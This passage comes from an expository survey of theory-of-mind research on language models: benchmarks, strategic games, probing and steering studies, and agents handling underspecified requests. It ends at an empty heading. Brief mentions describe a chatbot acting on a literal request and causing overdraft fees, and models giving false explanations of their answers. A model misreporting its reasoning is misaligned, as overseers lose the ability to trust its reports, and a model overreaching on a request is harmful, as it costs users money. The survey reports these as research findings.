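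In some of IntentGrasp's datasets, workers received an outline of a conversation with the intention already set and wrote it out in their own words. The labels should match what the workers were trying to express, but workers who wrote about booking a table, for example, did not actually want to book one. Because they were following an outline, they probably also stated their purpose more clearly than people who are busy, embarrassed or undecided.

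When annotators label what real people wrote, they infer the label from the text, so it is an inference just like the model's answer. If the two differ, the scoring always counts the model as wrong. Using several annotators doesn't solve this, because they can all make the same mistake. Three annotators who read Nora's "It's cold in here" would probably agree that she wants to be warmer. On the day she has gossip for Tom, all three would be wrong about her reason, and a model that gave the same answer would score 100%.

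IntentGrasp allows several correct answers when a text expresses several intentions, but this doesn't help with undecided speakers, such as a customer who hasn't decided whether to cancel her card or wait for it, because being undecided isn't the same as having two intentions. Hota and Jokinen kept the full distribution of people's answers for each message as well as the most common answer. Researchers can use such a distribution to check whether a model is unsure about the same messages as people, although readers may disagree about a message even when its writer knew exactly what she wanted.

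Asking the speaker is usually the best way to check the meaning of an ordinary request, since a customer normally knows why she wrote to her bank. It works less well for the propaganda and abuse in IntentGrasp. The writer of a misleading article has a reason to lie about its purpose, so an annotator who has read his other articles may be a more reliable source than he is.

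## Tests in which an inference about another mind must be used

A person can know something about someone else and still fail to use it. If Tom asks Nora where her sister is this week, Nora might say that she is in Tokyo, where it is the middle of the night, and then phone her sister for a chat ten minutes later.

Most written tests ask directly what a character believes or means, so the test-taker doesn't have to notice that a state of mind matters. An assistant acting for someone usually has to notice without being prompted that a belief matters, work out what the belief is, and then choose an action that takes it into account.

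### Mary and the mouldy crisps

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested these abilities separately with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions.

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No, because she can't see inside the can.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (She will pay.)
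3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

All three answers depend on Mary's ignorance, but only the first question mentions what she knows. The stories also leave out words such as "see" and "believe" that might prompt a model to consider her point of view. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, including the four below. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
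|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.0% | 40.6% | 22.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 93.5% | 35.3% | 15.5% |

Scores this far below 50% don't come from guessing. Claude 3 Haiku usually answered correctly that the character didn't know about the problem, then predicted three times out of four that she would act as if she did. It based these predictions on the facts of the story instead of her belief, like the child in a false-belief test who says that John will look in the box.

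Stronger models made the same mistake less often. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 (added in a later revision of the study) all scored above 95% on the first question. On the second, their scores fell by at least 30%, to about 70% at best. o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, had the highest score on the second question, 84.1%.

Gu and colleagues kept a story only if three annotators agreed on every aspect of it, which ruled out about two-thirds of their 3,600 drafts, so the remaining stories were bound to be easy for people. The mention of the mould may also mislead readers, as the labels on the transparent containers may have done. Still, Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent than the models across the three questions, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the models' errors.

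The third kind of error could hurt a chatbot's users. Suppose a man writes that he gave his son a toy on Monday and the manufacturer recalled it on Tuesday. A model that judged him by what it had read about the recall would blame him for ignoring a warning that the manufacturer had not yet issued.

### Working out the belief before the action

One possible remedy is to make a system infer what a person believes before it predicts what they will do. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to world models, AI systems that predict how a scene will change, for instance by generating the next few seconds of a video. In its example, which resembles a false-belief test, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she looks away. A system that tracks only objects wrongly predicts that she will go to the cabinet.

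Their system, MENTIS, uses an existing language model without further training and breaks the prediction into steps.

1. It lists the physical facts of the scene and what the people in it believe, want and feel.
2. It works out how much of this the person in question can observe or infer.
3. It divides each action she might take into a physical part and a mental part.
4. It predicts how each action would change both the scene and people's states of mind.
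5. It scores each outcome for physical plausibility, consistency with her state of mind and social appropriateness, and a fixed rule picks the winner.

The third step matters because the same movement can serve different purposes. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has hidden Bob's present in a closet and points him towards the kitchen to keep him from finding it. If she had forgotten where it was, she might have pointed the same way to help him find it. Bob would walk to the kitchen in both cases, but in the first Alice would expect him to find nothing there.

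Fei and Zhao report that the full procedure worked best with all eight language models they tested. Every model did worse when the mental information was left out, and the procedure helped most in scenes between people. Assodigitale's *Un nuovo modello per agenti AI integra credenze e intenzioni umane* (2026), an Italian news report on the study, gives average scores of 63.3 out of 100 for direct answers and 87.9 for the full procedure, compared with 98.5 for people. The models reportedly included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

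According to Assodigitale, the average rose to 77.9 with self-consistency, a method in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. On these figures, more than half of the improvement came from repetition alone, without modelling minds, and the full procedure added another 10 points. Annotators supplied the correct answers, so the scores measure agreement with them.

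### Choosing the same word as a partner

In these tests, nobody responds to the model's answer. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2024 that theory of mind benchmarks for language models are "broken" and that tests should measure whether a model adapts to a partner. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) adopts the distinction Riemer and colleagues drew between literal theory of mind, which is tracking or predicting what others think and do, and functional theory of mind, which is using those inferences to make sensible decisions.

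Rocca and colleagues, who work at Google, tested the functional kind with a two-player game. Each player has a profession, and both see the same four words in random order. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one round, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what each player knows.

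| What the players know | Expected choice |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches |
| The tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | scalpel |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle |

When both professions are known, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both players. The second version requires more thought because the surgeon doesn't know her partner is a tailor. She has no reason to choose "fabric" and can't tell that "stitches" would suit him. But she knows that he knows she is a surgeon, so "scalpel" is her best choice. The tailor can see that "stitches" suits them both, but he has to remember that the surgeon can't, so he should ignore his own profession and choose "scalpel" too.

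In the third version, "fabric" means something special to the tailor and "scalpel" to the surgeon, but neither can expect the other to know that. Rocca and colleagues reason that both should choose the ordinary word unrelated to either job.

Each of 14 models played ten such rounds against a copy of itself for each combination of the three versions and three prompts, making 90 games per model and 1,260 in total. Two players choosing at random would match one time in four, but would both choose the expected word only one time in sixteen.

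Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected match in nearly 100% of games in the first two versions. In the second version, most other models made it in only about 20–30% of games. They usually failed because the player who knew more chose the word for his own profession or the shared word. In the third version, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. With that reminder, they succeeded in only 10–30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it.

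In their written reasoning, the players often confused private knowledge with shared knowledge. A tailor making this mistake would choose "stitches" as if the surgeon also knew that her partner was a tailor. Each player's prompt had stated exactly who knew what, so the players only had to keep track of it while choosing a word. Some players did keep track of it but still chose badly.

The results for the third version are harder to interpret because the word list contains clues. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" might reasonably guess that his partner works in medicine and choose "stitches". Such guesses don't explain most of the failures, which happened because at least one player chose the word for their own profession.

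The study is a pilot with no human players. Ten of the 14 models came from Google, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only full-sized frontier model, so the results don't show how competing frontier models would do. Gemini 3.1 Pro also created the rounds and judged the players' reasoning. That may have helped it as a player, since its associations between words and jobs were more likely than other models' to match those in the rounds.

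### Acting so that someone believes something

People also use what they know about others' beliefs to change those beliefs. Jared Moore and colleagues studied this in 2025 with a game in which a player tries to persuade someone by presenting facts in a chat. Slater and colleagues tested whether a model could change characters' beliefs by controlling what the characters saw, without talking to them.

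For example, the player might have to reach a state where Olivia is in the cafeteria, the laptop is in reception, and Olivia believes it is in the break room. One solution takes three steps.

1. Send Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception.

If the player did the third step before the second, Olivia would see the laptop being taken away. Acting is harder than answering questions because a model can answer each question separately, but an action that achieves one goal can undo another.

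Slater and colleagues also turned each of their 600 tasks into ordinary questions to compare the two skills directly. Forty people did only the acting version, and each task went to one person. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| | Succeeded by acting | Answered all the questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
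| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the questions and the worst in this table for acting. GPT-5 had no such gap, but it succeeded by acting on 74 tasks where it failed the matching questions, and on 62 others it answered the questions correctly but failed when it had to act. Its score on the questions was therefore a poor guide to which tasks it could carry out. Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differed, but suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks that require action.

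The human score comes from people who used a drag-and-drop display, which the researchers introduced after people did unexpectedly badly with a text version like the one the models received. The researchers also excluded anyone who couldn't complete two simple practice tasks. GPT-5's success varied more than people's between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, which suggests that it relied more on the details of the setting.

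The characters were also far more predictable than real people. They went wherever the player sent them and believed only what they had observed. A real Olivia might ask why she had to go to the cafeteria, or assume that someone had moved the laptop, since people often borrow it.

### The inspection game

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used opponents that responded to how the player played. Mentalization here means inferring others' beliefs and intentions and using them to guide one's choices. The study compared 2,099 runs of language models with 251 people across two games.

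In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk at the same moment as an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee wants to work when the employer inspects and shirk when he doesn't. The participant was always the employee, and a computer program played the employer for 150 rounds. The program based its choices on how often the employee had worked and what its own past choices would lead her to expect, with some randomness added.

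Sohail and colleagues then fitted several mathematical models to each group's choices, to see which predicted them best. As in inverse planning, they were working backwards from behaviour. The models represent three depths of reasoning:

- Reinforcement learning: the employee repeats whatever has paid off and doesn't consider the employer at all.
- Fictitious play: she estimates how often the employer inspects and chooses accordingly.
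- Influence play: she also considers how her own choices affect what the employer will do next.

They also fitted a model of an employee who works at a fixed rate and learns nothing.

Influence play updates P, the probability that the employer will not inspect, after every round:

new P = old P + η × (what he did − old P) + κ × (what she did − what he expected)

"What he did" is 1 if he didn't inspect and 0 if he did. "What she did" is 1 if she worked and 0 if she shirked. The numbers η and κ determine how much she learns from each. Suppose P is 0.5, η is 0.3 and κ is 0.1. The employer doesn't inspect, which adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to P. The employee works, though he thought there was only a 0.3 chance that she would, which adds 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. P rises to 0.72, partly because an employer who has just seen unexpected work has less reason to inspect next time. If κ is 0, the last term disappears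 and the formula describes fictitious play.

Some models had to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-5 didn't receive this instruction because it already reasons before answering.

| Player | Average winnings per round | Rounds worked | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 27.8 | 47% | Influence play |
| People | about 27 | 34% | Influence play |
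| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 34% | Influence play |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 25.1 | 40% | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 22.4 | 23% | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 5% | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 1% | Reinforcement learning |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | not reported | None beat the fixed rate |

Only GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with the instruction to predict had winnings that did not differ significantly from people's. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% of rounds, and an employer that tracks such patterns soon learns to inspect.

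The formulas in the study imply that a round was worth 50 if the employee's choice suited the employer's and nothing if it didn't. If so, an employee who tossed a coin every round would average 25 whatever the employer did. People and GPT-5 did only slightly better.

This also suggests that some of the improvement from predicting first came without accurate prediction. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and it earned about what it would have by flipping a coin. Gemini's predictions were worse than chance, and it earned less than a coin flip would have. Both still won far more than before. DeepSeek had almost never changed its choice, so much of its gain probably came from becoming less predictable. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance, so only its improvement clearly involved prediction.

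### Rock-paper-scissors at three depths

The second game was rock-paper-scissors, against computer opponents that reasoned to different depths. A level-0 opponent keeps favouring one move, so if it has mostly played rock, the player should choose paper. A level-1 opponent counters the player's habits. If she favours rock, it plays paper, and she should switch to scissors. A level-2 opponent expects the player to counter its own habits. If it has mostly played rock, it expects paper and plays scissors, so she should choose rock. The player needs to reason exactly one step further than the opponent, because reasoning too many steps ahead can be as bad as reasoning too few.

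People played 40 rounds against every opponent, while each run of a model played 40 rounds against just one. GPT-5 scored much higher than people overall and did better as its opponents became more sophisticated, while people did slightly worse. DeepSeek did worse than people, and its scores fell sharply against more sophisticated opponents. Telling it to predict first made this decline less steep but didn't raise its overall score.

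The comparison was unfair to people. The models had a written record of the last ten rounds and as much time as they needed, whereas people had to remember the rounds and choose within three seconds. Keeping track of an opponent's habits is much of the task, so some of GPT-5's advantage may have come from the written record. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving both sides the same history would strengthen their claims.

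### What the fitted models can prove

If influence play predicts a player's choices better than the other formulas the researchers tried, that doesn't prove the player reasoned that way. Another process could produce similar choices, and the best formula on a short list can still predict them poorly.

Sohail and colleagues checked for this by using each winning formula to simulate new games. For people, influence play closely reproduced how often they worked, how often they changed their choice and how much they won. For GPT-5, it got the work rate and winnings right but predicted a change of choice in 43% of rounds, when the real figure was 53%. For GPT-4.1 without the instruction to predict, reinforcement learning predicted work in 59% of rounds, but GPT-4.1 worked in only 5%.

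Two other results show that the names of these formulas can mislead. Influence play fitted Gemini best when Gemini predicted first, even though its predictions were worse than chance. In rock-paper-scissors, the formula that best fitted people describes a player who works out the opponent's level and adapts to it. The same formula best fitted DeepSeek when it was not told to predict, but DeepSeek did much worse than people and failed to adapt to the most sophisticated opponent.

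Differences between individuals are a further check. People with a higher κ changed their choices more often and won more, as they should if κ measures how much they consider their influence on the employer. The researchers could not use this check properly on the language models because runs of the same model with the same prompt were almost identical, which makes 100 runs of GPT-5 more like one person playing 100 times than like 100 people.

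### Why a fixed opponent is easier to read than a person

In both games, the opponent followed the same rule throughout and the player saw its choice after every round, so evidence about the rule accumulated quickly. Suppose a player is considering two rules that always predict different moves in rock-paper-scissors, and the opponent makes the move predicted by its actual rule 60% of the time and each of the other two moves 20% of the time. Each round that fits the correct rule triples the odds in its favour, and each round that fits the wrong rule divides them by three. Over ten rounds, the player can expect six that fit the correct rule and two that fit the wrong one, which would turn even odds into 81 to 1 for the correct rule.

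Someone listening to Nora say "It's cold in here" has only one round to work out what she means, and no short list of rules she might be following. She may also want something different by the afternoon, and she can change her behaviour in response to the listener. If Tom shuts the window whenever she mentions the cold, she may start mentioning it when she has gossip to share, and he will then infer the wrong reason from his earlier observations.

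A chatbot often gets no feedback on whether it understood a person correctly. A user who gets the wrong kind of help may explain again, but may also accept the answer or close the window. A model that does well when it is told the result every time could do much worse when it has to judge from silence whether the user was satisfied.

The coordination game has no repeated rounds to learn from, but a player paired with its own copy has an unusually easy partner to predict, because the copy is likely to find the same word obvious. Rocca and colleagues propose testing pairs of people and then pairing models with people, whose associations are less stereotyped. For example, a real surgeon who cycles to work might choose "bicycle" even when she knows her partner is a tailor.

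## Evidence from inside language models

A model's answers don't show how it arrived at them. GPT-4 may say that John will look for his cat in the basket either because it has kept track of what John saw or because people in such stories usually look in the wrong place. To investigate further, researchers who have a copy of the model can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, and alter those numbers to see whether the answer changes.

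### Probes and interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. In each layer, a process called attention updates each token's list with information from the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next token.

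A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information out of these lists. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activity distinguishes requests from complaints. They run the model on many labelled examples of both, record a list x each time, and look for weights w and a constant b that make

probability of a request = σ(w · x + b)

high for requests and low for complaints. The term w · x multiplies each number in the list by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. They then try the probe on new remarks.

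*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when a probe works, the information is present in the model, but the model may not be using it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, though the child doesn't rely on her bones to know how old she is.

To test whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction to the list, such as the probe's own weights:

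new x = x + αw

A positive α raises the probe's estimate and a negative one lowers it. In patching, researchers replace the list with the one the model computed for a different text. If the answer changes as they predicted, and random changes of the same size have no effect, that part of the activity affects the answer. Andreas did something similar when he set his network's starting state to make it produce articles in one author's style.

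Probing and steering can give conflicting results. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) examined a direction in Google's Gemma model that barely separated the two classes in a test of truthfulness, scoring 0.596 where chance is 0.5. Steering along it still changed the model's behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even when an intervention works, it can remain unclear what the altered numbers represent.

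### Noor's oat milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang looked for representations of characters' beliefs inside two small open models in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained some probes to detect whether the statement was true and others to detect whether Noor believed it.

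In Mistral-7B, probes could read the facts from many attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but their accuracy exceeded 80% on a small group in the middle layers.

Simple word-spotting would not produce that result. Noor believes the statement about oat milk if she missed the swap, and the statement about almond milk if she saw it. The activity has to reflect the combination of what she saw and which milk the statement mentions, because neither alone determines whether she believes the statement.

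Zhu and colleagues then had the models answer two-option questions while steering them. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which a model answered both versions correctly.

| Model and direction of steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
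| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "the character believes this, and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Towards "the character believes this, and it is false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering along the combined direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs, so this part of its activity affects its answers. Steering towards the character's belief alone had no effect, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that the model's stronger representation of the facts outweighed it.

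DeepSeek's results are less impressive. Its accuracy rose on false beliefs but fell on true ones, and it hardly improved at answering both versions correctly. Steering may simply have made it more likely to give an answer that contradicted the facts, which is right only when the character is mistaken.

The combined direction also had some effect on other kinds of question. When the researchers applied the direction they found using questions about beliefs to questions about what a character would do, Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 30% to 40%.

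However, these representations are fragile. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Bortoletto and colleagues in which models' representations of the facts of a story were fairly stable, but their representations of other people's beliefs shifted when the prompt changed in ways that should not have mattered.

A later steering experiment shows how easily researchers can read too much into an improvement. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) used steering to raise a small Gemma model's accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes showed more activity linked to emotion and less linked to analysis, and they concluded that emotional understanding makes models succeed. But their questions came from BigToM, which Zhu and colleagues also used. If they kept its two answer options, guessing would score about 50%, so the steered model was still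 slightly below chance and its results are a poor basis for explaining success.

### How Llama finds Bob's beer

A probe can locate information about a belief without showing how the model works the belief out. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the whole process, mainly in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is then asked what Bob believes the bottle contains.

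The mechanism, called a "lookback", works like a cloakroom ticket. An attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the other half to the guest. The number doesn't describe the coat, but the attendant can find it later by matching the halves. The model likewise puts copies of the same label in two places and uses attention to match them.

1. The model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first object and beer is the first drink.
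2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle, next to beer's own label. At "coffee", it does the same for Carla and the cup. This binds each character to an object and its contents.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model copies their labels to the end of the prompt. Attention finds the matching pair at "beer" and brings back the label "first drink", but not yet the word.
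4. The model uses "first drink" to look back once more, and this time retrieves "beer".

A model processes the story before the question. Storing labels along the way lets it find whichever fact it needs to answer the question.

The best evidence for the third step comes from a patching experiment. Suppose the question is now about Carla's cup, so the right answer is "coffee". The researchers also run the model on a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer there is "tea". They then copy the activity at the end of the second prompt into the first. When they do this after layer 56, the model outputs "tea", so it must have retrieved the drink by then. When they do it between layers 34 and 52, the model outputs "beer", which answers neither question. That makes sense if the copied activity means "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original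 story. "Beer" would be unexpected if the model had already retrieved "tea" or were recalling a familiar answer.

Prakash and colleagues then added two sentences saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions and that Carla cannot observe Bob's. Bob should now know what is in the cup, so the correct answer to a question about his belief changes from "unknown" to "coffee".

The model seems to use another ticket here, creating a label at the sentence about who can see whom and a copy at the words that follow. Matching the two brings forward information about Carla, which the model adds to what Bob knows. The researchers tested this by patching in activity from a story where one character could see the other. Patching activity only at the sentence about seeing worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching it only at the question and answer worked after layer 31. In between, they had to patch both, as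 expected if the label and its copy must match. The retrieved information appears to be Carla's ordering label, but the researchers call this evidence preliminary because they can't confirm it using a story with only two characters.

Much of this mechanism isn't specific to minds. The four steps would work just as well for the question "What did Bob put in the bottle?" The step that uses what Bob can see comes closer to theory of mind, but the prompt helps a great deal by including explicit statements of who can observe whom and an instruction that characters form beliefs only about what they do or observe. Carla also doesn't know what is in the bottle, which is different from having a false belief about it. Prakash and colleagues report finding the same mechanism in BigToM stories, which do include characters with false beliefs, such as Noor.

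A control story with no mind in it can help show whether a mechanism is specific to beliefs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) includes a story about bus schedules that a transit agency printed before it moved a departure to an hour later. The schedules are now wrong about the bus, much as Noor is wrong about the milk, but they have no beliefs. If a model handled both stories in the same way, it would be tracking out-of-date information in general.

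The choice of models also limits the findings. Prakash and colleagues tried 15 models, and only three scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about seeing. The researchers traced the mechanism in those three, using stories on which the model had answered correctly. Their account therefore explains how a model succeeds on these stories, but not what goes wrong in the other 12.

### Damaging a few parameters

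The experiments described so far changed a model's activity while it processed a text, whereas Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, changed a model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. They estimated which parameters mattered most for false-belief stories and similar tasks, and excluded those that also mattered most for ordinary text. They then set each selected parameter to the average value of the other parameters in its group.

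In the basic version of Llama 3 8B, changing at most 0.003% of the parameters lowered the average score across eight kinds of item from 61.7% to 49.0%. Random changes had no such effect. This doesn't show that theory of mind is stored in those parameters, because the same changes also made most of the models worse at repeating a passage word for word and at MMLU, a broad exam covering subjects from law to mathematics.

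Wu and colleagues trace the damage to interference with how these models track word order, which in turn disrupts attention. A model that can't reliably find earlier words will have trouble with most tasks, including the example of Noor's milk. Jamba, which handles word order differently, scored slightly higher after the change (63.4%, up from 61.8%).

The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. After the damage, the version of Llama 3 8B with extra training to follow instructions became more accurate on false beliefs about a container's contents, rising from 87.5% to 96%. Its accuracy fell from 41% to 17% when the character had opened the container and looked inside. The model could still give the false-belief answer, and gave it more often in cases where that answer was wrong. Wu and colleagues also tried many amounts of damage and reported the most harmful for each model,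 so the typical effect was probably smaller.

### What a model represents about its user

Bob and Noor are characters in a text, but the person who matters to an assistant is its user. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education level and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B, one of Meta's chat models. The probes were right at least 91% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the model builds an internal representation of its user.

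*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated the task without a language model. A simple classifier that counted words and short strings of letters in the users' messages scored between 91% and 98%, almost as well as the probes. Another model had written the messages while playing different kinds of users, and its wording revealed which kind it was playing. Probes on Llama could have been detecting the same differences in wording. The paper notes that this doesn't show Llama lacks a model of its user. Testing for one would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the answer, as with Noor.

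*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses what three open models represent about a user into a single "user vector". Probes could read 13 attributes from the vector almost as well as from the models' full activity. This makes the information easier to study, but the probes would also succeed if the vector only recorded clues in the user's wording. Even an accurate profile doesn't contain the user's current purpose. A chatbot couldn't work out whether Nora wants the window shut from the fact that she is a middle-aged graduate.

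*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that models represent what a sender is trying to get across more reliably than they act on it. In some of its test items, the model tended to offer feedback regardless of what the sender wanted. For instance, someone who shares a poem just to share it might get a list of corrections.

The researchers tried to fix this by steering the model. They added the average difference in activity at the layer where the probe worked best, but this failed and often made the model ignore the sender's intent more. Using a direction calculated by another method, at another layer, did make the model respect the sender's intent. The model could therefore produce the right behaviour, but the activity that produced it was closely related to what the probe had detected, not identical to it.

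### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a draft paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, helps specify what such studies still have to find. A concept is something like *window*. A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false, such as *the window is shut*. An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or intending to bring it about. Nora wants the window to be shut and intends to get it shut, but she doesn't believe that it is. A probe for *window*, or even for *the window is shut*, would not distinguish between believing, wanting and intending.

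Chalmers is mainly concerned with an AI system's own attitudes. A machine that infers Nora's attitudes also has to represent whose they are. If it confuses "Nora wants the window shut" with "Tom wants the window shut", it gets the attitude and the proposition right but the person wrong.

He thinks probes suit belief-like states better than goals, because researchers need to know the right answer to train a probe. They can work out a character's belief from the story. Noor missed the swap, so she believes the pitcher holds oat milk. But they don't know a real person's intention unless she tells them, so a probe trained on annotators' guesses would learn to detect what the annotators inferred, including their mistakes.

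*CoSToM* (2026) looks for speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions in dialogues. It inserts a language model's activity into a second copy of the same model, which then answers questions about the speakers using only that activity. This can reveal more than a simple probe, but the second copy might work out the intention itself, even if the activity contains little more than the gist of the dialogue.

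Chalmers also describes a method by Feng and colleagues that reads out whole propositions. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which belong together, giving results such as "Greg lives in Italy". Similar probes might one day find a person, an attitude and a proposition, and show that a model has linked them correctly. Testing this would require changing Bob's story, because "Bob", "bottle" and "beer" belong together in the original whether the question is about what he believes, wanted or did. The link between them therefore can't show that the model distinguishes belief, desire and action. In a revised story, Bob might want the bottle to contain beer but believe that it contains cola.

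### Larger models and real conversations

The lookback mechanism has the strongest evidence of occurring in more than one model. Prakash and colleagues found it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and in Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which is nearly 30 times the size. Most of the other experiments used models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and Jamba's results suggest that a model with a different design may work differently.

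Outsiders can't run these experiments on the leading commercial models because the companies don't release the parameters. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that GPT, Gemini and Claude models, like open ones, sometimes confuse a fact with someone's belief about it. For example, a model told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final really is. This shared mistake is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because two models can make it for different reasons.

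AI companies can examine the internal activity of their own models. Chalmers discusses a 2024 study in which Anthropic broke down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. Chalmers considers this impressive evidence of concepts, but he says it isn't obvious that the method captures attitudes such as goals. Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, and the model may state its goals there in plain English. However, he cites research in which models often gave false explanations for their answers.

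Conversation is harder than any of these stories because nobody tells a chatbot that Nora can feel the draught or that Tom is behind a curtain. The restaurant stories state that kind of information outright, but in the ice cream experiment GPT-4 had to infer it, and often failed to conclude that Anna knew what she was looking at. The lookback mechanism may therefore explain how a model uses information about who knows what, but it leaves open how well the model can infer that information from an ordinary message.

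Even so, these studies provide evidence that test scores can't. The unexpected "beer" is good evidence that Llama follows a procedure that works for different names and drinks, and hasn't just memorised how such stories end. They can also separate two causes of the same wrong answer. In the story about the mouldy crisps, a model could say that Mary didn't know about the mould and still predict that she would report it. If a model has failed to represent what someone knows or wants, it may need better training examples or more information about the person. If it has represented this but didn't use it, as *They Infer What You Meant* suggests can happen, more examples of hints may not help, and developers will have to change how the model uses what it has inferred.

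## AI agents that act on incomplete requests

An AI agent that misjudges what its owner wants can delete her files or empty her bank account, while a chatbot that misjudges a character in a story just gives a wrong answer. The agent often has little information to work from, because people leave a lot out when they give instructions.

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a customer who tells her bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month and use her credit card. Instead, the chatbot pays immediately from her current account, leaving her with overdraft fees she can't cover. Her request is underspecified because it leaves out details that matter to her.

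Sikes and Sreedharan call a person's specification misaligned with her goals if some sequence of actions would achieve everything she specified but not everything she wants. By this definition, nearly every request is misaligned. For example, someone could satisfy "Close the window" by nailing it shut. People can still rely on such requests because listeners usually choose an action that both fits the words and is acceptable to the speaker.

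### Two people and one pair of earbuds

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether agents can act on incomplete requests to a simulated iPhone. In one example, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each.

| | |
|---|---|
| Literal result | The podcast plays through the colleague's AirPods |
| Wanted result | Both people hear all of it, equally loudly |
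| Clue in the request | They will wear one earbud each |
| Clue on the phone | Each earbud plays only its own stereo channel, and the balance is set far to the right |

When people share a pair of AirPods to listen to a podcast, an agent that did only what was literally asked would leave whoever had the left earbud straining to hear. The agent also has to switch on mono audio, which sends the full sound to both earbuds, and centre the balance. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so it then has to press play again. In one published run, an agent chose all the right actions. After connecting the AirPods, it looked up the audio settings because it had inferred that each listener would need the full sound.

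The official answer is still debatable. Audio balance is one of the phone's accessibility settings, and the user may have changed it because she hears badly in one ear. If so, she will want it restored after the podcast, but the scoring requires only that the agent centre it.

### What the agents missed

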